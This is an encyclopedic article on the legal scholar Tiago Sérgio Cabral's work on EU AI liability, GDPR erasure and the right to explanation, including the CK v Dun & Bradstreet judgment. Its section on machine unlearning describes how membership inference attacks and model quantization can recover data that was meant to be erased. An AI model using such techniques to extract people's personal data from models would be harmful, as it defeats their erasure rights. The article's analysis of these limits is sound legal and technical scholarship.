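# Tiago Sérgio Cabral on AI liability, data protection and the EU AI Act

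## Who Cabral is and which laws he writes about

Tiago Sérgio Cabral is a Portuguese legal scholar and former practising lawyer, known for his work on how European Union (EU) law applies to artificial intelligence (AI). He has written about who pays when an AI system causes damage, whether people can have their data erased from a trained model, and whether they can demand an explanation of an automated decision. His more recent papers concern the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and how it identifies the systems that need strict rules.

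Much of this writing is about what general laws, drafted for other purposes, require of machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. Companies have to work this out too. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, most organisations in Portugal face legal risk less from a lack of regulation than from the difficulty of applying existing rules to new technology.

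Cabral earned a law degree from the University of Minho in 2017 and a master's in EU law there in 2019, according to Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese register of researchers' CVs. He practised from 2018, first at Vieira de Almeida (VdA) in Lisbon, then at Cuatrecasas in 2021 and 2022, and then at Hunton Andrews Kurth in Brussels until September 2025. Hunton described his work there as advising clients on the GDPR, cross-border transfers of personal data, responses to cybersecurity incidents and AI regulation.

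He kept up an academic career alongside the practice. He has been a researcher at JusGov, the research centre of Minho's law school, since 2021, and was managing editor of the school's *UNIO – EU Law Journal* from July 2020 to October 2024. Minho awarded him a doctorate in September 2025, the same month he became a legal and policy officer at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them. His OECD profile lists him in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and in the OECD's Expert Group on AI Incidents. His Ciência Vitae profile, which includes entries from 2026, still lists the Commission post as current.

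DG CONNECT also houses the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act. The European Commission (2026) expects to recruit about 40 contract staff for the office over 2027. Cabral's profiles don't specify his unit within DG CONNECT, so they aren't evidence that he works on enforcement.

### Regulations, directives and two ways of dealing with harm

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies as it stands in every member state. Companies in Braga and Helsinki must follow the same articles, and a national court can apply them without waiting for its own parliament to act. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Portugal*, written before the Act was final, noted that the Act would apply directly in Portugal, alongside a national implementing law. Such a law fills in local matters, such as which authority is responsible for supervision.

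A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each member state then writes its own legislation to achieve that result, a step called transposition. Someone with a claim usually relies on the national statute, so the same directive can work better in one country than in another. For example, member states transpose and enforce the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading advertising, to differing degrees. Cabral and the legal scholar Iakovina Kindylidi observed in *Sustainability of AI* (2021) that this leaves the directive's use against false environmental claims limited and fragmented.

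Laws also differ in when they apply. Preventive rules impose duties before any harm occurs. An authority can inspect and fine a company even if nobody has been harmed, but the fine goes to the state and does not compensate victims. Compensation rules apply after someone has been harmed, and a court decides whether someone else must pay for the loss. The prospect of paying may also make companies more careful.

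The AI Act is preventive and product liability law compensates. The GDPR is largely preventive but has a compensation rule of its own.

### The GDPR, the AI Act and product liability

The GDPR is a regulation that has governed the handling of information about identifiable people since 2018. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must have a legal ground such as consent or a contract. It must explain what it does with the data to the data subject, the person whom the data describe, and respond when that person asks to see, correct or delete them. National authorities can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Article 82 allows a data subject who has suffered damage to claim compensation.

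The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI by risk. Wahal (2025), a legal and policy officer at the AI Office, gave examples of the levels in a presentation: the Act prohibits social scoring, sets requirements for AI in employment and medical devices, requires disclosure from chatbots that impersonate humans, and has no rules for spam filters or AI in video games. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works and check that it conforms before selling it. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Both answer mainly to public authorities, and the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages.

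The AI Act is modelled on product safety law, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals points out in *EU Digital Laws* (2026). The maker of an AI system is in roughly the same position as the maker of a lift or a toy, who has to show that the product meets safety requirements before it goes on sale. The GDPR starts instead from each person's fundamental right to data protection. Lawyers therefore cannot assume that a system that satisfies one law also satisfies the other.

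Cabral's papers on the AI Act predate two changes. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", an amending regulation that became applicable on 27 July 2026, aims to simplify implementation and reduce overlaps with other legislation, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). On 2 August, the AI Office gained powers to supervise generative AI models and fine companies that fail to meet their obligations, as Jornal Económico's *Das multas ao maior controlo* (2026) reported.

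Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the producer must compensate an injured person who proves the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Lawyers call this strict liability because the injured person need not prove that the producer was careless. The 2024 Directive expressly covers software but applies only to products marketed after 9 December 2026, so courts will keep applying the 1985 rules to older products for years.

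In September 2022, the Commission also proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It decided in 2025 to withdraw the proposal. Some members of the European Parliament objected, but the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" because it considered the AI Act and the new product liability rules sufficient, according to wired-gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*.

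When a company buys software that ranks job applicants, it is the controller under the GDPR and must tell each applicant how it uses their data. Under the AI Act, the software's developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the company is its deployer. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has no claim under product liability law, which covers death, injury, property damage and, since the 2024 reform, loss of data, but not a lost job opportunity. If the same company's warehouse robot malfunctions and breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim against the robot's manufacturer without proving negligence. In several of the disputes Cabral writes about, as in the applicant's case, a person has plainly lost something but it is unclear which law, if any, gives them a remedy.

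### The writings and the roles behind them

Cabral is a lawyer who advised companies and later joined the Commission, and he wrote these works in different roles. Some of his firms' clients had to comply with the laws he was analysing. He wrote everything he published before September 2025 in a personal capacity, and none of it represents the Commission's view.

Cabral published his first article on AI, a survey of opportunities and challenges in robotics, in *UNIO* in 2018. Two peer-reviewed articles followed in 2020, while he was an associate at VdA. One, in the *Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law*, was about whether the 1985 Product Liability Directive was adequate for AI. The other, "Forgetful AI" in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, was about the right to erasure. In 2025, the year he finished his doctorate and left Hunton, he published *Rethinking the List-Based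 Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, in which he criticises how the EU defines and updates its list of high-risk uses.

The 2021 article with Kindylidi differs somewhat from Cabral's other work because it deals with consumer law and the environmental impact of AI. Cabral signed it as a researcher at Minho, though he also practised law that year. EU law requires traders to tell consumers the "main characteristics" of what they sell, and Kindylidi and Cabral considered whether the energy an AI product consumes or saves could be one of them. They found no clear duty to disclose it, so a trader who says nothing about energy is generally within the law. But a trader who advertises an algorithm as trained entirely on renewable energy must be able to back up the claim.

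They allowed for exceptions. If the driving software in an autonomous car cut fuel consumption by 40%, that might well count as a main characteristic, whereas an AI feature that made a games console use 5% less electricity than a rival would probably not influence a buyer. They proposed that the AI Act, then still a draft, require providers of high-risk systems to record environmental effects in the technical documentation and disclose them to consumers. Legislators adopted only a small part of this proposal. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document known or estimated energy consumption and give that information to authorities on request, but not to consumers.

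"AI and the Right to Explanation" is the most relevant of the book chapters. Hart published it in a 2021 collection on data protection and AI. It too dates from Cabral's time at VdA, which announced it in French as the work of "l'avocat" (the lawyer). A 2023 chapter in Portuguese, published when he was at Hunton, covers data protection when courts use AI. In 2020 he also wrote a guide to AI for data controllers with Alessandra Silveira, a professor at Minho.

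A 2025 paper on the AI Act's requirement that staff who work with AI understand it is on SSRN, a repository for scholars' manuscripts. Ciência Vitae lists it as a journal article, but SSRN does not peer-review papers, so it has had less outside scrutiny than the *Nordic Journal* article. Cabral's doctoral thesis, on where the GDPR and the AI Act support each other and where they may conflict, passed a university examination with the highest mark available. A book in Portuguese on data protection and AI, which Ciência Vitae lists as in press for 2026, dates from after Cabral moved to the Commission.

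Cabral's blog commentary is shorter and quicker. In 2021, within weeks of the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, Cabral and Kindylidi published an overview of it on the blog WhatNext.Law, and Cabral wrote a preliminary assessment for the legal news site EU Law Live. He was an analyst there from 2020 to 2025. He also wrote for the blog of *UNIO*, which he helped to run. In October 2022 he signed a note there as managing editor, with Silveira, on the bulk retention of communications metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when.

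Cabral's January 2025 essay on the same blog, which he signed as a doctoral candidate while also practising at Hunton, is about police access to data, not AI. It discusses the Landeck case, which began when Austrian police found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, seized the recipient's phone and tried unsuccessfully to unlock it. They had no authorisation from a court or prosecutor and did not tell the owner. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice declined to limit such searches to serious crime, because that would leave too many offences unpunished. According to the court's summary, *Access by the police to data contained in a mobile telephone* (2024), national law must define the factors that justify access, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand except in urgent cases. The police must also tell the owner the grounds once doing so can no longer harm the investigation.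 In his title, as listed on CitDig's *blog de UNIO* page, Cabral calls the judgment a failure to balance privacy, data protection and law enforcement interests appropriately.

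## Who pays when an AI system causes damage

A company that sells an ordinary vacuum cleaner can test it and be fairly sure how it will behave in a customer's home. It is harder to be sure about a robot that keeps learning after the sale, because its behaviour also depends on what it learns from its owner and surroundings. Lawyers call this the foreseeability problem. Cabral (2018), in *Robotics and AI in the European Union*, doubted that a producer could ensure such a product would always work as intended.

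Cabral was a master's student when he wrote the article, which weighs broad options without going through the 1985 Product Liability Directive clause by clause. If the manufacturer pays for all the damage a robot causes, consumers are well protected, but companies may develop riskier products outside the EU. If the manufacturer pays only for damage caused by errors in the data it supplied, it does not pay for accidents that it could not have predicted or that the user caused. But consumers then have less reason to trust the technology, and manufacturers have less reason to invest in fail-safe mechanisms.

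Owners could also be liable. Two identical robots can behave differently because their owners fed them different data. Cabral's example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after users deliberately taught it racist language. He considered liability for deliberate tampering, but thought it could be unfair to make owners pay for damage caused by data they had supplied by accident, because they would have to stay alert whenever the robot was near.

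Cabral preferred compulsory insurance. He argued that it would not overburden either side and that manufacturers would still invest in safety to keep their premiums down. But an insurance scheme needs a rule about who buys the policy and whether it pays out when nobody was at fault, and he did not propose one. He put off the question of whether robots should be legal persons, and so liable themselves, until they are advanced enough to have rights as well.

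Cabral also warned that trying to protect consumers as much as possible could overburden European companies and shield users who had caused damage through malice or negligence. The 1985 Directive already addressed part of this concern by letting courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly to blame. But if a careless owner's robot injures a visitor and a defect contributed to the accident, the manufacturer owes the visitor full compensation and has to recover any share from the owner under national law.

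Cabral's 2020 *Maastricht Journal* article, "Liability and artificial intelligence in the EU", analyses the Directive's shortcomings on AI and possible ways to adapt EU law, according to VdA's notice. The notice does not list the shortcomings or the solutions, so it cannot show which of his proposals, if any, legislators later adopted. EU institutions were working on the same problem, and the European Commission had published its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that February.

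### A robot accident under the 1985 rules

In this invented example, Ana buys a household robot that tidies rooms and carries laundry. It works safely for a year. Then the manufacturer sends it a software update overnight, and the next morning the robot drives into her at the top of the stairs. She falls and breaks her wrist.

Ana's injury is easy to prove. The 1985 Directive treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that people have a right to expect, and few people would expect a robot to push its owner down the stairs. The timing is a bigger problem for her, because the manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This robot had worked safely for a year before the update.

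Ana could reply that the update was itself a product, which the manufacturer put into circulation the night it sent the update. But the Directive defines products as movable items, plus electricity, and lawyers disagreed about how far that included software, according to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026). The same dispute would affect a claim against an outside company that had written the update. Ana could also argue that the robot was unsafe from the start because it installed updates without checking them, but she would need technical evidence.

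The manufacturer has most of that evidence, including the update's code, the test results and perhaps the robot's logs. The 1985 Directive gives Ana no right to see it, so she depends on her own country's court procedure to get access. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, but proving a defect in software she cannot inspect may be just as hard.

The manufacturer may also have the "development risks" defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went into circulation. This could help a manufacturer whose robot has learned to do something that no test would have revealed. An article on the *development risks defence in the digital age* starts from the premise that an injured person has no claim if the producer of an AI product can rely on the defence. The 1985 Directive let member states exclude it,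 so Ana's chances could depend on where she lived.

### The same accident under the 2024 Directive

Suppose instead that the manufacturer marketed the robot after 9 December 2026 and that Ana's country has put the 2024 Directive into national law. Under the Directive, software is a product whether it comes inside a robot or separately, so Ana can claim against both the robot's manufacturer and an outside company that wrote the faulty update. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

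The date of sale matters much less under the new rules. A manufacturer that can still update a robot keeps control of it, and if an update makes the robot dangerous, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold. The same applies if it fails to supply a necessary safety update. Older machines may still lead to disputes. If a robot sold in 2025 receives a faulty update in 2028, the robot falls under the old rules, but a court might treat the update as a new product.

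To decide whether the robot was defective, a court considers the robot's ability to learn, its connections to other products and the cybersecurity requirements that affect its safety. A breach of the AI Act can also make a product defective, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product Liability Update for Consumer Products in the EU*. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Legislators thus placed most of the risk of unforeseeable behaviour on manufacturers, which is close to the option Cabral thought in 2018 could be unfair to them.

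Ana also has a better chance of getting evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and the time of the update, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from Ana.

Under Article 10, the court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if Ana shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused her injury during ordinary use. A robot suddenly driving into its owner could well count as such a malfunction. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

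Another presumption covers technically difficult cases, such as one where the robot only brushed against Ana and engineers cannot agree why. If she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or its link to her injury, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that Ana fell before the robot reached her. It also keeps the development risks defence, but must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the robot was still under its control, including the night of the update.

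The new rules also let Ana claim for psychological harm and corrupted data, and property claims no longer have a minimum value, as Morais Leitão's *New rules on product liability* (2024) explains. She still has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but the limit is now 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

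*The Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide to national implementation, describes the reform as a "gamechanger" for manufacturers. De Boiscuille, in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, sees it as an update of the old regime that still has limited ability to compensate victims. The change is large for an accident like Ana's, but De Boiscuille's doubts are more persuasive when a defect is subtle, because the claimant may need expert evidence even to show that the defect is likely.

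### National laws to apply the Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive. By 24 June 2026 only Hungary had finished, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands were among the countries that had published drafts. Portugal and Romania were still doing preparatory work, and thirteen countries, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026) also lists transposition as still to be done in Portugal.

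The delay matters because a claimant normally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. If Ana's country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite a statute that contradicts it.

The national drafts also differ, although the Directive aims for full harmonisation. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on technically difficult cases, which may make the presumption easier to use. Finland excludes the development risks defence, while Germany's draft keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Faegre Drinker reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on interpreting the Article 10 presumptions.

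### The AI Liability Directive

A wrongly rejected job applicant has no product liability claim and has to sue under other rules, often national ones that require proof of fault. The AI Liability Directive would have made such lawsuits easier to prove.

The proposed AI Liability Directive's first measure would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The applicant would have had to show that her claim was plausible and that she had already tried to get the evidence from the defendant, according to VdA's *Proposal for a Directive on AI Liability* (2022). If the defendant refused to comply with the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

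The second device was a rebuttable presumption of causation. If the applicant showed that the provider had trained the software on poor data, in breach of the AI Act, and it was reasonably likely that this breach had influenced the software's output, the court would presume that it had. She would not need to show how the poor data had affected the output. But she would still have to prove that the output, such as a low score, had led to her rejection.

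Cabral does not appear to have published a view on the proposal. His January 2026 publication list includes no work devoted to it, and VdA's note has no named author and dates from after he left the firm.

In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, private law scholar Mindy Duffourc identifies a gap in the proposal. Its presumption linked a defendant's fault to the AI's output, but the proposal had no rules on what counts as fault when AI is involved. When a medical AI system that nobody can fully interpret harms a patient, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault.

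Several governments had other objections. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, recounts that Italy, Austria and others had no comparable procedure for early disclosure of evidence. By October 2024 France was arguing that the proposal "does not seem justified", and Czechia pointed out that no court cases showed a need for it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October.

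Nannini argues that the withdrawal burdens businesses, especially small ones, because they now face 27 national regimes for harms outside product liability. The burden is real, but the proposal would have removed only part of it, because it set minimum standards, allowed countries to keep rules more favourable to claimants, and left national law to define fault and damage. Two members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, complained in a letter to the Commission in April 2025 that negotiators had dropped key safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them.

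### Whether claimants need more help

In February 2025 Cabral discussed on the blog EU Law Analysis whether people could sue companies that had failed to train their staff to understand AI. He wrote that proving damage and causation "may continue to be major obstacles" to private claims over AI. He acknowledged that Article 10 may make claims against producers easier, but thought courts were unlikely to accept that poor training was a product defect or had caused a particular loss.

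Article 10 supports Cabral's point about damage. Its presumptions cover the defect and the causal link, but the claimant must always prove the damage, which is easy with a broken wrist and much harder with a missed job opportunity. His doubt about causation is strongest outside product liability, where the 2024 presumptions do not apply. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has some help, because EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she has established facts that suggest discrimination.

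The European Parliament has long wanted to go further, and in 2020 it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to *AI liability directive*, its page on the proposal's history. Its resolution also included compulsory insurance, which Cabral had favoured two years earlier. The Commission's 2022 proposal postponed both ideas to a review five years after the transposition deadline, but the proposal's withdrawal ended that plan. Hacker (2022) called the Commission's overall approach "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives*.

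In a July 2025 study for the Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini revived the case for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim. Bertolini found even the 2024 Directive inadequate for complex, opaque and autonomous systems, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove fault or a defect, but this alone would not remove the two obstacles Cabral named, proving the damage and proving that the AI system caused it.

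Others doubted that the EU needed a second directive. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee asked the legal affairs committee, which led on the file, to propose rejecting the directive. Duffourc thinks that national courts can adapt fault-based law to AI and that harmonisation may work better if it builds on their experience. That approach depends on cases reaching court. Czechia took the absence of cases as a sign that existing law was adequate, but it could equally mean that people harmed by AI cannot gather enough evidence to sue.

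## Erasing personal data from AI and explaining its decisions

The GDPR gives people some rights that they can use without proving damage. They can ask a company to show them their data (Article 15) or delete it (Article 17), and they can contest certain automated decisions (Article 22). A company can easily delete a customer's file, but it is less clear what it must do with a model trained on many such files, or how it should explain the model's decisions.

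### When Article 17 requires erasure

People can have their data deleted only if one of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies. The main ones are that the controller no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent and the controller has no other legal basis for processing the data, the person has successfully objected to the processing, or the processing was unlawful. The controller normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific or statistical research.

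In *Forgetful AI* (2020), Cabral considered separately whether a valid erasure request reaches the training dataset, the mathematical model, and the results of applying the model to new data. His abstract lists these questions and his aim of finding interpretations that allow "seamless AI development" while respecting data protection. It does not give his answers or reasons, so it is unclear from the abstract alone whether he thought a company must ever delete a model. His aim suggests that he was more optimistic than some earlier writers. Fosch-Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li had concluded in *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* (2017) that it may be impossible to fulfil the legal aims of the right to be forgotten in AI.

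### A request to a credit-scoring firm

The GDPR and later guidance partly answer Cabral's three questions. Suppose a credit-scoring firm holds a record of Rui's loans and missed payments. It trained a model on his record and a million others, used the model to give him a low score, and sent the score to a bank. Rui asks the firm to delete everything.

Credit agencies usually keep records like Rui's on the basis of their legitimate interests, not consent, so he has no consent to withdraw. To have the record erased, he has to object on grounds relating to his own situation, and the firm can keep it if it has compelling reasons that override his. His case is stronger if the firm has kept the data too long. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep information about people's discharge from their debts longer than the public insolvency register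 did, and that people could have it erased. SCHUFA had stored the information for three years, while the register deleted it after six months.

If Rui succeeds, the copy of his record in the training dataset must be deleted too. Removing his name would not be enough if his date of birth, address and loan history still identified him.

The score is also Rui's personal data, even though the firm produced it. The firm must delete it on the same grounds and tell the bank it has done so, unless telling the bank is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The bank is a separate controller, and banking rules may require it to keep its file on the loan application. Deleting the score also does not reverse the bank's refusal.

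The model is the difficult part. If it is a simple statistical formula, it consists of a few dozen numbers, such as how many points to deduct for a missed payment. Rui's record influenced those numbers very slightly, but nobody could work out his payment history from them. Other models retain individual records. A "nearest neighbour" model, for example, scores each applicant by comparing them with stored examples of past borrowers, and large language models can memorise passages of their training text. Article 17 covers personal data, so Rui needs to show that the model contains information about him, not just that it was trained on his record.

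### When a model counts as anonymous

In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, rejected any such general rule in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, and told authorities to assess each model individually.

Under the Board's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract the personal data used in training from the model itself, and that somebody could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities can look at how the model withstands known attacks, such as membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular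 person's data was used in training. They also expect the developer to have documented why it considers the model anonymous.

The firm's simple formula would probably pass. The GDPR would then not apply to the model, and Rui could not demand its deletion, even if he had a strong claim to have the record deleted. If an attack could recover his missed payments, the model would contain his personal data and Article 17 would in principle apply to it too. Rui could not practically run such an attack himself, so he would depend on the authority to investigate.

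The Board's test supports Cabral's decision to treat the dataset and the model separately, because the same request can succeed against one and fail against the other. But the Board did not set out a procedure for erasing one person's data from a model. It noted that authorities can order a company to delete a dataset, or the model itself, if the company trained the model unlawfully and a milder measure would not work. Any such order must be proportionate. Destroying a model trained on a million people's data to satisfy one valid request would be hard to justify if the company could remove Rui's data another way.

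### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The most reliable one is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. This is cheap for a typical credit-scoring model, which firms update regularly anyway, so Rui's firm could leave his record out when it trains the next version. But retraining a large language model can take months and cost many millions of euros, so researchers have looked for shortcuts that adjust the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data.

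Some of these shortcuts hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and people routinely use it to run models on cheaper hardware. Models treated with methods designed to keep them useful retained on average 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed, and this rose to 83% after compression.

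This matters for the Board's test, which considers what outsiders can do as well as what the developer can do. A chatbot that refuses to repeat someone's address may still contain it. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can compress the model and may recover the address. A company that relies on approximate unlearning therefore needs to test the model against such attacks before telling a data subject that it has erased their data.

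Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that even a model fully retrained without a particular record may still infer its contents from other data. Unlearning also doesn't help much with information that a model makes up. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* raises the question of whether people can have inaccurate personal data deleted when an AI system produced it. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, there may be no training record of it to remove, and the developer may have to filter the chatbot's answers instead. Bilsin (2024), in *Navigating EU Data Protection Law*, discusses the right to be forgotten in AI text generators.

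### The dispute over a right to explanation

Suppose Rui would rather know why his score was so low. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

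The GDPR mentions an explanation in recital 71, not in Article 22. Recitals form the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this means how the system works in general or why it reached a particular decision.

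Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". They considered and rejected three routes to a right to explanation. The safeguards in Article 22 do not include an explanation, which legislators had mentioned in the preamble instead of the binding text. Articles 13 and 14 concern what a controller tells people when it obtains their data, normally before it has made any decision that could be explained. Article 15 lets people ask afterwards, but it uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14 and refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing, which suggests general information given in advance.

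Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argue that this information must at least enable people to exercise their other rights. Theirs is the better argument on Article 15. Rui can hardly contest a score if he knows only that the firm considers income and payment history, because he cannot tell which counted against him.

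Cabral joined this debate with his 2021 chapter, "AI and the Right to Explanation: Three Legal Bases under the GDPR". VdA, his firm at the time, wrote that the chapter analyses whether people have the right and what its legal bases might be, but did not name the three. Wachter and her co-authors also examined three routes, but Cabral may not have chosen the same ones. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, lists Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 and recital 71 as sources that scholars have proposed, so several combinations are possible. An adviser to the Court of Justice later cited the chapter in a way that gives the clearest evidence of one of Cabral's bases.

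### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret.

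In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed Article 15 by telling CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK challenged that decision before Vienna's Administrative Court.

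The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give CK. The expert listed, among other things, the personal data used, the mathematical formula behind the score and the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to provide data on at least 25 comparable people so that she could check the result. The court had reason to worry about accuracy, because the information CK received showed a very good credit rating, but the actual assessment had lost her a €10 contract. It asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure Article 15 required.

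The case was on hold until the Court decided another about SCHUFA's credit scores. In December 2023 the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its client made the final choice.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) then gave his Opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Advocates General give the Court independent advice, which the judges do not have to follow. He concluded that the agency must explain its method, its criteria and how it weighted them, in terms that CK could understand. In his view, it did not have to disclose the algorithm, which would mean little to someone without technical training.

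The Advocate General cited Cabral at point 67 for the statement that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The footnote cites the chapter without a page number. The citation suggests that Article 15(1)(h) is one of Cabral's three bases and that Cabral accepts the right exists. An earlier footnote lists the chapter among works that take differing positions, including the article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, and so does not endorse any of them. JusGov (2024), Cabral's research centre, reported that the Advocate General had cited the chapter in clarifying the nature of the explanation that people must receive. At point 67, however, he cited it for the narrower point that Article 15 confers the right, and he relied on other authors and on official guidelines for what the explanation must contain.

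### What the Court decided

The Court gave judgment on 27 February 2025. In the text published by BAILII, a free database of court decisions, it agreed with point 67 and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. It did not mention Cabral. The Court looked first at the wording of the article in several languages and then at its purpose. It reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them.

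The agency must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Rui, for example, might learn that he would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of three. Wachter and Mittelstadt had promoted such explanations, called counterfactuals, in a later article with Chris Russell.

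The Advocate General had also wanted people to get enough information to verify objectively that the method led to the result. AlgoSoc had pointed out that this would be hard to combine with a short, simple explanation, especially for complex models. The Court did not include the requirement in its answer. It held that people can check the accuracy of their personal data through the general right of access, and that the agency had to explain why CK's actual profile differed from the favourable score it had shown her. Omitting the requirement makes the right easier for companies to comply with, but people may be unable to test whether a plausible explanation is true.

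The Court ruled that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide in advance how the competing rights should be balanced. The agency could therefore no longer refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrecy, but CK was not guaranteed access to the formula.

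The judgment supports Cabral on the main point, that the GDPR gives people a right to explanation, and rejects the narrow reading of Article 15 that Wachter and her co-authors proposed. It does not confirm that the right has three legal bases. The Court found the right in Article 15(1)(h), used recital 71 and Article 22 to interpret that provision, and did not decide whether any other article would be enough by itself. One basis is enough for someone in CK's position, but others could matter to people who want an explanation without having to request access, or whose case falls outside Article 22.

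Some writers remain cautious about whether the GDPR gives a right to explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article mainly about the AI Act, says Articles 13 to 15 primarily give rights to information, not a substantive right to a detailed explanation. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, except perhaps on whether the explanation must be detailed. Much of the remaining difficulty is technical. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* argues that debates about the legal wording overlook how hard it is to explain a model's outputs. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, connects the right to the GDPR's principle of data protection by design. Under that approach, a lender would consider whether it can explain a model before choosing it, not after a customer complains.

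### Article 86 of the AI Act

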